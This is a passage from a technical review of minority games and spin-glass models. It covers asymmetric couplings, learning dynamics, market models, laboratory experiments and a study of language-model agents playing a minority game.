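Suppose M = 2, and −1 wins after "+1, +1" and "−1, +1", while +1 wins after the other two histories. Starting from "+1, +1", the winners are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The history then alternates between "+1, −1" and "−1, +1", so "+1, +1" never returns and "−1, −1" never occurs.

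In larger games, the cycle contains only a small share of the histories. In simulations by Marsili and colleagues, its length grew as √P, as it would if each history led to another at random. In that case, after k different histories, the chance that the next one is a repeat is about k/P, so a repeat becomes likely once k is around √P. With 1,024 histories and random successors, the average cycle contains about 20 of them.

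The agents then need to coordinate only on the histories in the cycle. In effect, α falls from P/N to a value proportional to √P/N, which goes to zero as the population grows with P/N held constant. For 1,000 agents and 1,024 histories, α would drop from about 1 to about 0.02. With random histories, even the best equilibrium at α = 1 has a loss per agent of at least 0.19, while at α = 0.02 the lowest loss in the one-step solution is practically zero. In this case, random histories get even the size of the losses wrong.

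Marsili and colleagues expected the same locking at any positive η for which every agent settles on a single strategy.

### Couplings that depend on the agents

Nothing that a magnet's spins do can change its couplings, and the same holds for the agents in the game with random information. With real histories,

J_ij = Σ ρ^μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ,

where ρ^μ is the share of rounds in which history μ occurs and the sum runs over all histories. The tables still fix every ξ, but each ρ^μ depends on who wins after each history, and so on how the agents behave.

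In the three-agent game from earlier, J₁₂ is ½ and J₂₃ is −½ because the two information states are equally common. If the agents' own actions made state 1 occur in two thirds of the rounds, J₁₂ would become 2/3 and J₂₃ would become −1/3. The strategy tables would still be quenched disorder, but the couplings would not, because they would depend on the agents' actions.

This also weakens the role of H as an energy. Slow learning lowers H if the history frequencies stay fixed, but they shift while the agents learn, and a shift towards strongly biased histories raises H. Coolen therefore considers methods unsuitable for real histories if they require a function that learning always lowers.

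For standard agents above α_c, the analogy with a magnet holds in a weaker form, because the spins help set their own couplings. Once the history frequencies have settled, the agents' long-run habits minimise the H that those frequencies define, which is the basis of Challet and Marsili's solution. The couplings change far more when the history locks into a cycle. With 1,024 histories and a cycle of 20, about 1,000 rows of every agent's tables drop out of the couplings.

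## When the agents have no common energy function

Agents in the standard minority game lower the predictability H because their couplings are symmetric (J_ij = J_ji). All agents respond to the same total, so any two agents affect each other's payoffs equally. In many other games, influence is asymmetric. A predator gains what its prey loses, and a small supplier may depend on a customer that hardly depends on it. Agents in such games generally have no common energy function, so the parts of spin-glass theory that start from an energy do not apply.

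### Why symmetry matters

In a magnet, the pull of the other spins on spin i, Σ J_ij m_j, is the downhill slope of the energy with respect to m_i. J_ij is the rate at which the slope in direction i changes with m_j, and J_ji is the rate at which the slope in direction j changes with m_i. For any smooth energy function the two are equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. If they differ, no energy function can produce the pulls, unless the difference arises only because some agents learn faster than others. In that case each agent still moves downhill at its own rate.

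In the two-agent game Matching Pennies, agent 1 wins if both choose the same action, and agent 2 wins if they choose differently. If both play +1, agent 2 gains by switching to −1, and agent 1 then gains by following. Agent 2 now gains by switching back to +1, and agent 1 by following again, which returns both to where they began. No energy function can decrease with every one of these switches, because the starting point would then have a lower energy than itself.

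*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* examines which states learning can keep returning to in small games. The set of these states tends to be large when the players' incentives conflict strongly, as in Matching Pennies, and small when they align.

### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

In *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023) turned the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet into a game in which the symmetry of the couplings can be varied. Each of N agents chooses s_i = +1 or −1 and earns s_i Σ J_ij s_j, where the couplings J_ij are random and fixed and need not equal J_ji. In Sherrington's dormitory example, the students would choose their own dormitories, and some would want to live with people who want to avoid them.

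*Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) builds the same model from two-player games. In every round, each agent plays one game against every other agent and must use the same action in all of them. Suppose that when agent j plays +1, agent i earns 3 by playing +1 and 1 by playing −1, and that when j plays −1, i earns 0 by playing +1 and 4 by playing −1. Playing +1 then earns i 2 more than playing −1 in the first case and 4 less in the second. Writing these differences, 2 and −4, as J + B and −J + B gives J = 3 and B = −1. Agent i therefore has an incentive of 3 to match agent j and a built-in preference of 1 for the action −1. Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied the case in which every B is zero.

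Chan and Galla draw the couplings from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/(N − 1), where σ sets the size of the payoffs and has nothing to do with the volatility. The correlation between J_ij and J_ji is a number c from −1 to 1:

- At c = 1 the two are equal. A switch that raises an agent's own payoff then raises the group's total payoff by twice as much, so the agents share a potential, which is an energy with the sign reversed.
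- At c = 0 they are independent.
- At c = −1 they are opposite, and every pair plays a version of Matching Pennies. Apart from a constant, one agent's gain is the other's loss.

The agents learn from scores, as in the minority game. They update only after many rounds, as in the batch game, and add to each action's score the average payoff that the action would have earned. They also forget a fixed share of their old scores at each update. The parameter λ is this share divided by the learning rate Γ, so a small λ means a long memory. For slow learners,

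dm_i/dt = (1 − m_i²)[Σ J_ij m_j − λ ln((1 + m_i)/(1 − m_i))],

where the soft spin m_i now compares the actions +1 and −1 instead of two strategies. The sum pulls the agent towards the action that pays better, and the logarithm pulls it back towards coin tossing. Because the logarithm becomes infinite at m_i = ±1, no agent ever freezes completely.

### When coin tossing becomes unstable

Agents without built-in preferences can all choose between the two actions by tossing a coin. No agent then gains by changing, because its two actions are equally good when its opponents play both equally often. Whether the population stays in this state depends on how small preferences change over time.

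Let y_i be the number for which m_i = tanh(y_i), as in the thermal minority game. The equation becomes

dy_i/dt = Σ J_ij m_j − 2λ y_i.

When the agents are close to tossing coins, m_i is almost equal to y_i, so the couplings act on the preferences as a matrix. A pattern of preferences that is an eigenvector of this matrix, with eigenvalue μ, grows at the rate μ − 2λ. If μ is complex, the pattern also rotates, and it grows only if the real part of μ − 2λ is positive.

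For a large random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues fill an ellipse in the complex plane. Its half-width is (1 + c)σ along the real axis and (1 − c)σ along the imaginary axis. The largest real part is therefore (1 + c)σ, and coin tossing becomes unstable when λ falls below

λ = (1 + c)σ/2.

(One line of Chan and Galla's derivation gives this edge as σ/(1 + c), but their ellipse and final formula both require σ(1 + c).) At c = 1 all eigenvalues are real, and preferences grow or shrink without rotating. At c = −1 all eigenvalues are imaginary, so preferences cycle as in Matching Pennies, and any forgetting damps the cycles.

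The table below gives the threshold for five values of c. The third column uses a formula that Garnier-Brun and colleagues quote for the number of pure-strategy equilibria. The last column gives the highest average payoff any combination of actions could produce in a large population.

| c | Threshold λ | Pure equilibria for 100 agents | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 4 × 10^8 | 1.53σ |
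| 0.5 | 0.75σ | 2 × 10^5 | 1.32σ |
| 0 | 0.5σ | about 1 | 1.08σ |
| −0.5 | 0.25σ | practically none | 0.76σ |
| −1 | 0 | none | 0 |

### Twice the magnet's temperature

At c = 1 one can compare the game with the magnet directly. Where learning stops,

m_i = tanh(Σ J_ij m_j / 2λ).

The average of a spin in a field h at temperature T is tanh(h/T), so 2λ plays the part of the temperature. Coin tossing becomes unstable at 2λ = 2σ, but a magnet with the same couplings freezes at T = σ. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trace the factor of two to the Onsager reaction term, which the game's equation lacks. The magnet's equation is

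m_i = tanh([Σ J_ij m_j − (σ²/T)(1 − Q) m_i] / T),

where Q is again the average of m_i². For small m_i, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, 2σ, can sustain itself if T = 2σ − σ²/T, and the only solution is T = σ. Without the reaction term the condition is T = 2σ.

The reaction term is missing because learners respond to one another more slowly than spins do. A spin's neighbours follow each of its flips, so the feedback from its own influence, which the reaction term subtracts, favours neither direction. Slow learners respond to each other's average behaviour. If an agent slightly prefers +1, the others gradually learn to behave in ways that reward +1, whatever the agent plays in the current round, and its preference grows stronger. Physicists call the equation without the reaction term "naive" because it is only an approximation for the magnet. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a review,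 points out that it is exact for slow learners in the game.

The same reasoning explains the factor 1 + c. The 1 would be there even if an agent's habits had no effect on the others, and the c comes from the echo. At c = 0, the echoes from different opponents cancel, and the game's threshold, 2λ = σ, coincides with the magnet's freezing temperature. When c is negative, the echo opposes the agent's preference and makes coin tossing more stable.

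### One fixed point, many or none

Chan and Galla distinguish three regimes. Above the threshold, learning reaches the same fixed point from every starting point. Below it, agents with positive c typically reach one of many fixed points, while agents with negative c keep changing their habits indefinitely.

They tested this by simulating games of 100 players. For each combination of c and λ, they drew 20 games, started each from 40 different initial conditions and ran it for up to 50,000 steps. Where the theory predicted a single fixed point, nearly all games had exactly one. In one example with c = −0.5 and σ = 1, where the threshold is 0.25, all players ended up choosing each option with equal probability at λ = 0.3. With the same payoffs and λ = 0.1, their habits never settled.

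At c = 1 slow learners must settle, because they always lower the function

−½ Σ J_ij m_i m_j + λ Σ [(1 + m_i) ln(1 + m_i) + (1 − m_i) ln(1 − m_i)].

The first sum is the magnet's energy, and the second penalises strong preferences. No such argument is available for other values of c.

The theory locates only the edge of the first regime. The boundary between the other two comes from simulations and may depend on population size. Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied agents who always choose the better-scoring action, which corresponds to λ near zero when memory is long. With 128 agents, some games reached a fixed point even at c = 0. But for very large populations, their equations for a single representative agent suggest that habits stay close to a fixed arrangement only if c is above roughly 0.8 (converted from their own measure of asymmetry). Below that value, choices eventually lose all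 resemblance to earlier ones, although the number of pure equilibria still grows exponentially with population size for any positive c. So part of the regime with many fixed points in Chan and Galla's simulations could turn into persistent fluctuation in larger populations.

Even with a common energy function, fast learners may not settle. At c = 1, agents who remember only the last round fall into a two-round cycle in which about half of them switch every time. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives another example, with two groups of agents, one learning three times as fast as the other. The population settles when both groups learn slowly, but becomes unstable or chaotic when both learning rates rise in proportion.

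Strongly competitive agents may not find the equilibrium even if it is unique. For c between −1 and 0, the only equilibrium in a large population is for everyone to toss coins. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that agents with long memories instead keep strong but changing preferences. When c is close to −1, their choices oscillate, and their average payoff is positive, whereas it would be zero if they all tossed coins. Slow learners found the equilibrium only at c = −1.

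### Satisficing outcomes

Even at c = 1, where learning settles, the agents don't reach the best arrangement. The highest possible average payoff is 1.53σ, twice the magnet's ground-state energy of 0.763 per spin, because each coupling contributes to the payoffs of two agents. Learners with long memories reached about 1.40σ, or 8% less, which is still much better than the average payoff of about 1.01σ at a typical pure equilibrium.

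Garnier-Brun and colleagues call these results "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for solutions that are good enough but not optimal. Simon's decision makers stop searching when they are satisfied, but these agents stop only when no agent can gain by changing alone.

It is hard to predict which agents will do well in a large population. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran the same game from different starting points at c = 1, the correlation between agents' final payoffs in different runs shrank towards zero as the population grew. They also expect tiny changes in the couplings to reshuffle the winners and losers, just as such changes rearrange the magnet's ground state.

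When couplings were symmetric or nearly so, a little noise in the agents' choices raised the average payoff because it let them leave poor arrangements. Noise also helps in the crowded phase of the minority game. Here it also produced ageing, in which the population stays near one arrangement for a long time, then moves to an unrelated one, and the stays get longer the longer the game has run. Heimel and De Martino did not find ageing in the batch minority game.

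Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude from these results that complex games are generally unlearnable, and that only a planner who knew every coupling and had enormous computing power could find the optimum. The first claim is broader than their evidence. They varied the length of memory, the noise and the asymmetry, but all their agents used the same kind of score learning. Agents who could communicate or move in groups might do better.

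### Built-in preferences

Chan and Galla found that agents all choose between the two actions with equal probability only in games without built-in preferences. If the B_ij are random and nonzero, each agent has a total preference h_i, the sum of its B_ij, which acts like the field on a spin. Above the threshold there is still one fixed point, but each agent favours one action. As the preferences grow, the agents split into two groups, one nearly always playing +1 and the other −1.

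Built-in preferences make learning more stable. In one simulation with c = −0.5 and preferences half as large as σ, the players settled when λ was 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25 for the game without preferences. They still fluctuated when λ was 0.05.

The reason is that committed agents react little to others. The fixed point is stable if σ² × avg(r_i²) is less than 1, where r_i is the change in m_i per unit of outside influence,

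r_i = (1 − m_i²) / [2λ − (1 − m_i²) c σ² χ],

and χ is the average of r_i. An agent with m_i near ±1 has a response near zero and hardly passes disturbances on. Frozen agents in the minority game are insensitive for the same reason.

Chan and Galla also studied a version with "producers", who always play, and "speculators", who play only when they expect to earn more than a set amount. With c = −0.5 and long memories, adding speculators at first made learning less stable, as one might expect, since producers act like a built-in preference for the speculators. But when speculators made up nearly the whole population and required a moderate payoff, they played so rarely that they hardly disturbed one another, and learning became stable again.

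### Two players with many moves

Similar behaviour occurs with only two players if each has many possible moves. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew random payoffs for such games and let the players learn from scores that gave less weight to older results. They found the same three regimes: one fixed point, a huge number of fixed points, and chaos.

In the 2011 preprint of that paper, Galla and Farmer describe simulations with 50 moves per player. In the chaotic regime, a move could be likely for a short time and then almost disappear, with a probability as low as 10^(−72). They found that the motion can explore a very large number of independent directions. A situation then hardly ever comes close to repeating itself, so an observer can't predict an opponent from similar past situations, as they could if there were few directions. Galla and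 Farmer therefore conjectured that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past data. This conjecture, though unproven, gives a reason to expect Garnier-Brun and colleagues' conclusion to hold beyond one learning rule. An observer who knew the payoffs and the learning rule could still calculate the next move, since these players follow a deterministic equation.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the calculation to more players. When payoffs are negatively correlated, the threshold value of λ grows roughly as the square root of the number of players, so the region with a single fixed point shrinks. Two players in a zero-sum game reach a fixed point if they forget at all, but three or more can remain chaotic. The simulations were small because the payoff tables grow quickly with the number of players. Each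 player had 50 moves to choose from in the two-player games and only 4 in the five-player games.

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, by contrast, the threshold stays at (1 + c)σ/2 for any number of players N. This is because each player's payoff is a sum over pairs of players, and Chan and Galla reduce the size of each pair's payoffs as N grows. In the games of Sanders and colleagues, a player's payoff depends on the whole combination of actions.

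### Which tools survive

When the couplings are asymmetric, the formula exp(−E/T) no longer applies. The replica method then has no partition function to average, and the pictures of energy valleys and barriers lose their meaning. Garnier-Brun and colleagues state that equilibrium statistical mechanics applies only when the couplings are symmetric.

Generating functionals survive because they follow the learning rule directly. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game they lead to the equation of a single agent,

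dy/dt = cσ² ∫ G(t, t′) m(t′) dt′ + noise(t) − 2λy,

where G is the response function from the batch minority game, and the noise has the statistics that the population itself produces. The integral is the echo of the agent's past habits. At c = 0 it vanishes, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues could calculate how fast the agents' choices change in the chaotic state. For agents with long memories who always choose the better-scoring action, the correlation between past and present choices fades over about 2.8 times the length of their memory.

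The stability test also applies without an energy function. At c = 0 it becomes avg[(1 − m²)²] < (2λ/σ)², which is de Almeida and Thouless's condition for the magnet at temperature 2λ. The game therefore has the same stable phase as the magnet, with the same boundary, even though only the magnet has an energy function. Beyond the boundary, the magnet has many metastable states, while the game has persistent fluctuations.

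One can still count fixed points, because a fixed point requires only that each agent prefers its current action. The replica method can then average the logarithm of their number over random couplings. But the count does not show where learning leads. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also tried assuming that the single agent settles at a fixed point. At c = 1 this assumption gives the replica-symmetric solution of the naive equations, but below the threshold its predictions disagreed with their simulations, even for nearly symmetric couplings.

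The magnet's ground state still determines the best possible average payoff at every c. The group's total payoff contains J_ij and J_ji only as a sum, so it depends only on the symmetric part of the couplings, and Giorgio Parisi's solution of the magnet gives its maximum. The last column of the table above uses the value 0.763 from that solution. For c below 1, this total is an energy that a planner could try to optimise, but the agents' own learning does not follow it.

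## Evidence from markets, laboratory players and language-model agents

The replica solution describes a large population of agents who draw their strategy tables independently at random, never change them and gain by being in the minority. Traders, experimental subjects and language models may break any of these conditions. Physicists have compared the game with market prices, economists have had people play it for money, and language models played it in a small 2026 study.

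### Traders who may abstain

The game can be read as a market if +1 is an order to buy one share and −1 an order to sell one. A is then the excess of buyers over sellers, and the logarithm of the price changes by A/λ in each round, where λ measures how easily the market absorbs orders. If λ is 10,000 and buyers outnumber sellers by 100, the price rises by about 1%.

Galla and colleagues' review describes two well-documented regularities in real price changes. First, large changes are much more common than a bell curve allows. Their frequency falls as a power of their size, with an exponent between 3 and 5. If the exponent is 4, a change of ten standard deviations is 16 times rarer than one of five, whereas under a bell curve it would be about 10^16 times rarer. Second, price changes show volatility clustering, in which large changes tend to follow large changes, whatever their direction.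 The correlation between the sizes of two changes falls slowly, as a power of the time between them with an exponent of 0.1 to 0.3.

The standard game has neither. Above α_c its totals follow a bell curve, and far below it crowd swings give them a distribution with several peaks, which no real market shows. Trading volume never changes because every agent trades in every round.

In the grand-canonical minority game, agents can stay out. (Physicists call a system grand-canonical if its number of particles can vary.) Several groups introduced it independently. Challet and Marsili, in *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model*, solved a simple version with two kinds of agent. Producers always trade, like companies that have to change currency for their business. Speculators have one random table each and decide only whether to follow it. A speculator's score changes in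 each round by

−a × A − ε,

where a is the action its table prescribes and ε is the gain per round that it demands. The higher the score, the more likely the speculator is to trade. (The paper gives the probability of trading as 1/(1 + exp(ΓU)), where U is the score. The exponent needs a minus sign, or successful speculators would stay out.)

The soft spin is now φ_i, the share of rounds in which speculator i trades, and in the long run these shares minimise

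H + 2ε Σ φ_i.

The second term acts like a magnetic field that pushes every spin the same way. When ε is not zero, the minimum is unique and the replica-symmetric solution is exact.

When there are as many producers as information states, speculators who join exploit the regularities that the producers leave, and both predictability and volatility fall. At about 4.15 speculators per state, almost nothing is left to exploit. Beyond that point, nearly all further speculators stay out if ε is slightly positive, but if it is slightly negative they keep joining and volatility rises again. The number of active speculators therefore jumps at ε = 0, much as the magnetisation of iron jumps when a weak field reverses.

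### Large fluctuations in small markets

For an infinite population, the theory gives a bell curve at every ε except zero, but Challet and Marsili's simulations produced fat tails at ε = 0.01. With 20 speculators per state (about 570 speculators and 28 states), volatility clustered, and the probability of a change larger than x fell as x^(−2.8). The corresponding exponent for real markets is about 3, which agrees with the figures above because the exponent for changes larger than x is one less than the exponent for their frequency. With 200 speculators per state, the exponent was 1.4, which makes extreme changes far more common than in real markets, and volatility no longer clustered.

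Noise in the speculators' scores explains this. As in the standard game, the noise grows with volatility and is partly correlated across agents. Usually the steady drift of the scores dissipates these correlations. Near the critical line the drift is almost zero, so a burst of volatility can make many speculators enter or leave the market together, which keeps volatility high.

In a larger population the shared part of the noise is weaker, so the drift has to be closer to zero for anomalous fluctuations to appear. The range of parameters that produces them shrinks as N^(−1/4), so a population 16 times larger has a range half as wide. Challet and Marsili used this balance between noise and drift to predict where the volatility starts to depart from the infinite-population solution. With one fitted constant, the prediction matched simulations of five different sizes.

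### Why realistic prices do not identify the mechanism

Challet and Marsili concluded that real markets operate close to a phase transition. They did not explain why a market would stay there, and nothing in their model keeps the number of speculators near the required value.

The match with real prices is also fragile. Challet and colleagues report exponents of about 3.5 for the frequency of price changes and 0.3 for volatility clustering, both close to real values, but in some cases a slight change in the starting scores removed both regularities and left price changes following a bell curve. Even with the same parameters, whether the regularities appear may depend on the draw of the strategy tables. Letting speculators forget old scores removes the dependence on starting scores, but according to *Stylized facts in minority games with memory* it also makes fluctuations grow unexpectedly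 over very long times.

Quite different models also produce the same regularities. Galla and colleagues describe a minority game in which everyone always trades, but in amounts that depend on the agents' changing wealth. This game also has fat tails and volatility clustering near its critical point. Random processes with no agents produce power laws if the noise multiplies the price changes instead of adding to them. Challet (2005) notes in *Inter-pattern speculation* that volatility should cluster in any model where something makes traders move in and out of the market.

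Volatility clustering in real markets goes together with large swings in trading volume, as Challet and Marsili point out. This suggests that participation matters, but it is little evidence about whether traders are playing a minority game. Galla and colleagues add that the models hold λ constant, although liquidity in real markets varies and could itself cause some of the fluctuations.

### What a trader is paid for

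The minority rule itself is disputed. Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, object that a purchase earns nothing at the moment of buying. Suppose a trader buys together with the majority. The price rises and the trader pays the higher price. If the majority buys again in the next round, the price rises further and the trader gains, and if the majority sells, the trader loses. The payoff is therefore

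a(t) × A(t+1),

the action in one round times the total in the next. Being in the minority pays when the price is about to turn, and being in the majority pays while a trend lasts. In a simulated minority game with 501 agents, the agent with the best minority score did consistently badly in terms of wealth, while the agent with the worst did relatively well.

In the dollar game, agents score their strategies with the new payoff. In Andersen and Sornette's simulations of it, the price rose towards infinity or fell towards zero within a few hundred rounds. When a majority keeps buying, the price keeps rising, which rewards the strategies that prescribe buying. Andersen and Sornette call this a "stubborn majority" and compare it to a speculative bubble. The gains come at the expense of the market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of all excess orders.

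Andersen and Sornette then allowed each agent only one open position at a time. The price series now had fat tails and volatility clustering, and the market maker nearly always won. This is another example of a different mechanism producing realistic prices, and they do not consider realistic prices proof that a model is relevant.

Ferreira and Marsili, in *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, replied that a dollar-game agent that buys in one round judges its strategy by the profit from selling in the next, without actually selling. If everybody did sell, A(t+1) would equal −A(t), and the payoff would become −a(t) × A(t), which is the minority payoff.

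In less extreme cases, two equal groups of agents opened positions in alternate rounds and closed them one round later. Volatility then had a minimum, as in the minority game, and agents kept switching strategies. Predictability also behaved as in the minority game for α above about 0.4, but not below. Without real closing trades, the dollar game behaved like the majority game, with most agents sticking to one strategy and the market remaining predictable at every α.

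An agent who expects price changes to reverse also expects to gain from being in the minority, while one who expects them to continue expects to gain from being in the majority. Either belief can be self-fulfilling, since a market full of agents who expect reversals produces reversals, and a market full of agents who expect trends produces trends.

Challet split the payoff of a trade into three parts. Orders take time to execute, and other people's orders move the price in the meantime. Suppose a trader decides to buy, but net buying raises the price by 3 before the purchase goes through. When the trader decides to sell, the price is 10 higher than at the decision to buy, and net selling lowers it by 2 before the sale goes through. The profit is 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. The losses of 3 and 2 are minority payoffs, because the trader would have done better acting against the crowd. The gain of 10, which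 the trader would have made if orders went through at once, is a majority payoff, because it depends on other people buying as well. The majority part matters more the longer the trader holds, so someone who trades constantly, such as a market maker, plays something close to a minority game.

The results about the critical point therefore depend on the types of agents trading. Rewarding the majority reverses the sign of the couplings and removes the phase with zero predictability. Mixing populations can also change the transition. When Ferreira and Marsili combined equal numbers of minority players and dollar players who actually closed their positions, volatility kept falling as α decreased to about 0.1, and the transition either vanished or moved below that value.

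### People in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments set the payoffs, so they can test whether people behave like the model's agents. In *A laboratory experiment on the minority game* (Bottazzi and Devetag, 2003), groups of five people stayed together for 100 rounds, and those in the minority earned a fixed amount. The experimenters varied how many past outcomes appeared on the screen and how much players learned about one another.

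Five players choosing by coin toss would produce an average of 1.56 winners per round, out of a maximum of two. Bottazzi and Devetag (2002), in *Coordination and self-organization in minority games*, found that their groups did better than chance on average in every treatment. Showing players how everybody else had chosen did not improve the result significantly. According to Devetag (2007), in *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games*, a longer record of past rounds did seem to help.

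The players did better than chance, which agrees with the model at intermediate α, but their individual choices differ from those of its agents. Many players repeated their last choice more often than chance. In the model, an agent's actions after two different histories come from unrelated rows of a random table, so it should repeat its last choice only about half the time. Devetag also reports that choices depended more on the player's own earlier choices than on which side had won.

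To observe strategies directly, Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2014) had people write them down in *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*. In a chapter of Linde's thesis, *Evolution and Strategies in the Minority Game*, they criticize the physics literature because researchers choose the agents' strategies more or less arbitrarily. A random strategy table may have no rationale, yet the agent keeps it forever.

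Participants played the five-player game in the laboratory and then programmed a strategy. A computer tournament ranked all the strategies, and the top five earned their designers money. The tournament ran in five weekly rounds, and designers could revise their programs after seeing the results. They submitted 107 different strategies, which varied widely. Together these did about as well as coin tossing, and coordination did not improve significantly over the five weeks.

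This differs from Bottazzi and Devetag's result, possibly because their players faced the same four opponents for 100 rounds and could settle into complementary habits. A program written for a tournament has to cope with whatever opponents it meets.

Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra then let the strategies compete in an evolutionary simulation in which successful ones spread. Four fairly simple strategies survived, none of which had done very well in the tournament, and coordination became much better. In another simulation, which the thesis reviews, agents with new random tables replaced half of the least successful fifth of the population every 10,000 rounds. Volatility then stayed below the coin-tossing level even for short memories, where the standard game has its crowded phase. The disorder in that model is no longer quenched, because the tables that remain depend on how well they did.

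*The Minority Game Unpacked* (Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner, 2011) studied how people reason in a three-player game. Each player was a team of three people who discussed the game and decided by majority vote. The version published in 2014 concludes that the results support models of reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked. The agents in the minority game are also reinforcement learners, so this supports the general idea that people keep scores. But each agent has a fixed pair of strategy tables and scores both, including the one it did not use, and none of these experiments shows that people do that.

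Groups of three or five also cannot test the phase transition, which is sharp only in large populations.

In *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces*, Andersen and de Peretti (2020) tested the dollar game in ten market experiments. In each, ten students could buy, sell or do nothing for 60 periods while reading real news items, chosen to give no overall reason for the price to change. The price still formed a clear bubble in one experiment and a bubble a tenth the size in another.

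They fed these prices to simulated dollar-game agents with random tables, and looked for moments when many of the tables prescribed the same action whatever happened in the next round. With a memory of two rounds, the history "up, up" can be followed only by "up, up" or "up, down", so a table that prescribes buying after both is already committed to buying. When the shares committed to buying and to selling differed by more than 20 percentage points, the simulation forecast the direction of the next price change. The forecasts were right every time in the experiment with the large bubble, and often right in others. The success in the bubble is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecast that the price would keep rising would presumably also have done well.

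### Language models

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested how much a better model helps in a minority game when competitors use it too. In each run, 11 agents played 100 rounds, of which the last 50 counted. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All received the same neutral prompt with the last three winning sides, their own recent choices and payoffs, and their total score. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. The agents had no strategy tables and did not know which model the others were using.

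| Agents running the stronger model | Share | Its average payoff minus the weaker model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 |

The edge disappears at a share of about 0.13 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.16), estimated by interpolating between the first two rows. Chong and colleagues counted an edge of 0.05 or less as gone; a threshold of zero would have given 0.17. At a share of 0.55, the stronger model clearly lost to the weaker one.

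A simple calculation gives nearly the same threshold. Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side after each history, and the stronger agents play the opposite side with probability q. From runs with only weaker agents, Chong and colleagues estimated that each chose its preferred side about 54% of the time, a net pull of 0.078. From runs with one stronger agent they estimated q at 0.74, a net pull of 0.474 in the other direction. The two pulls balance when the share f of stronger agents satisfies

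0.078 × (1 − f) = 0.474 × f,

or f ≈ 0.14. With fewer stronger agents, their side is the minority and they win. With more, they become the majority themselves.

The agreement is not strong evidence, because the prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. The weaker agents' lean is barely distinguishable from zero. The single stronger agent's edge of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, and the result for six stronger agents rests on two runs, −0.25 and −0.41. No runs had four or five stronger agents, so the reversal could begin anywhere between stronger-agent shares of 0.27 and 0.55. All the results come from one pair of models and one prompt.

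The cause of the reversal is clearer than its starting point. The choices of any two agents running the stronger model had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while those of the weaker agents were almost uncorrelated. When the six stronger agents out of 11 choose the same side, they are the majority and lose. They need not have been trying to outguess the weaker agents, because a shared rule that ignored the weaker agents would give the stronger ones an edge of −0.28, close to the measured −0.33. If the six had split between the two sides as well as possible, they would have kept an edge of +0.36.

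When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, σ²/N was 2.59 and each agent lost 0.40 points per round. Each lost 0.26 when all ran the weaker model, and each would lose about 0.25 if all tossed coins.

Chong and colleagues then gave every agent a private random number in each round, which it could use to break the symmetry. This lowered the correlation among two and among six stronger agents, but not among three, and it did not restore the advantage. Even a single stronger agent's advantage fell from +0.11 to −0.04. With six stronger agents, the difference was −0.24 in the only run.

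By the same calculation, randomizing helps only if the stronger agents do it more often as their share grows. With six stronger agents out of 11, each would have to replace its choice with a coin toss at least 86% of the time. From the logs, the agents appear to have randomized much less. Their choices matched the obvious rule (side A if the number is below one half) in 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

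### Copies and the replica average

The replica calculation assumes that agents draw their strategies independently, so that the total A can be treated as a sum of many small independent terms. Copies of one model break this assumption. The combined imbalance of 100 agents is typically about 10 if they choose independently and 100 if they all follow the same rule. With a pairwise correlation of 0.24, as between two copies of the stronger model, it is about 50.

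The gap widens as agents are added because, at a fixed correlation, the imbalance eventually grows in proportion to the number of agents, as in the crowded phase. If the correlation of 0.16 that Chong and colleagues measured among 11 copies also held among 101, σ²/N would be about 17.

The coupling J_ij also changes when two agents have the same two tables, rising from its usual size of about 0.06 to about ½ with 64 information states. At this coupling, the agents would lower H by using different tables, but standard learning does not lead them to do so because every result changes both agents' scores by the same amount. If they start with equal scores, they always prefer the same table.

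Crowds also form in the standard minority game, but there they arise from learning and disappear when α is large enough. More information does not separate copies of an agent that respond to it in the same way. Chong and colleagues' experiment used a memory of three rounds, which gives α ≈ 0.73. This is above the critical point, in the range where independent agents with random strategy tables coordinate better than chance.

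People seem to fit the assumption of independent strategies better than language models do, judging by the variety of programs that Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra collected. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which two players earned a reward for choosing differently. Copies of the same language model still chose the same option 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humans. Using a variety of models might not fully solve the problem, because Chong and colleagues also cite a finding by Ross and colleagues that the actions of different language models become more correlated as the models become more capable.
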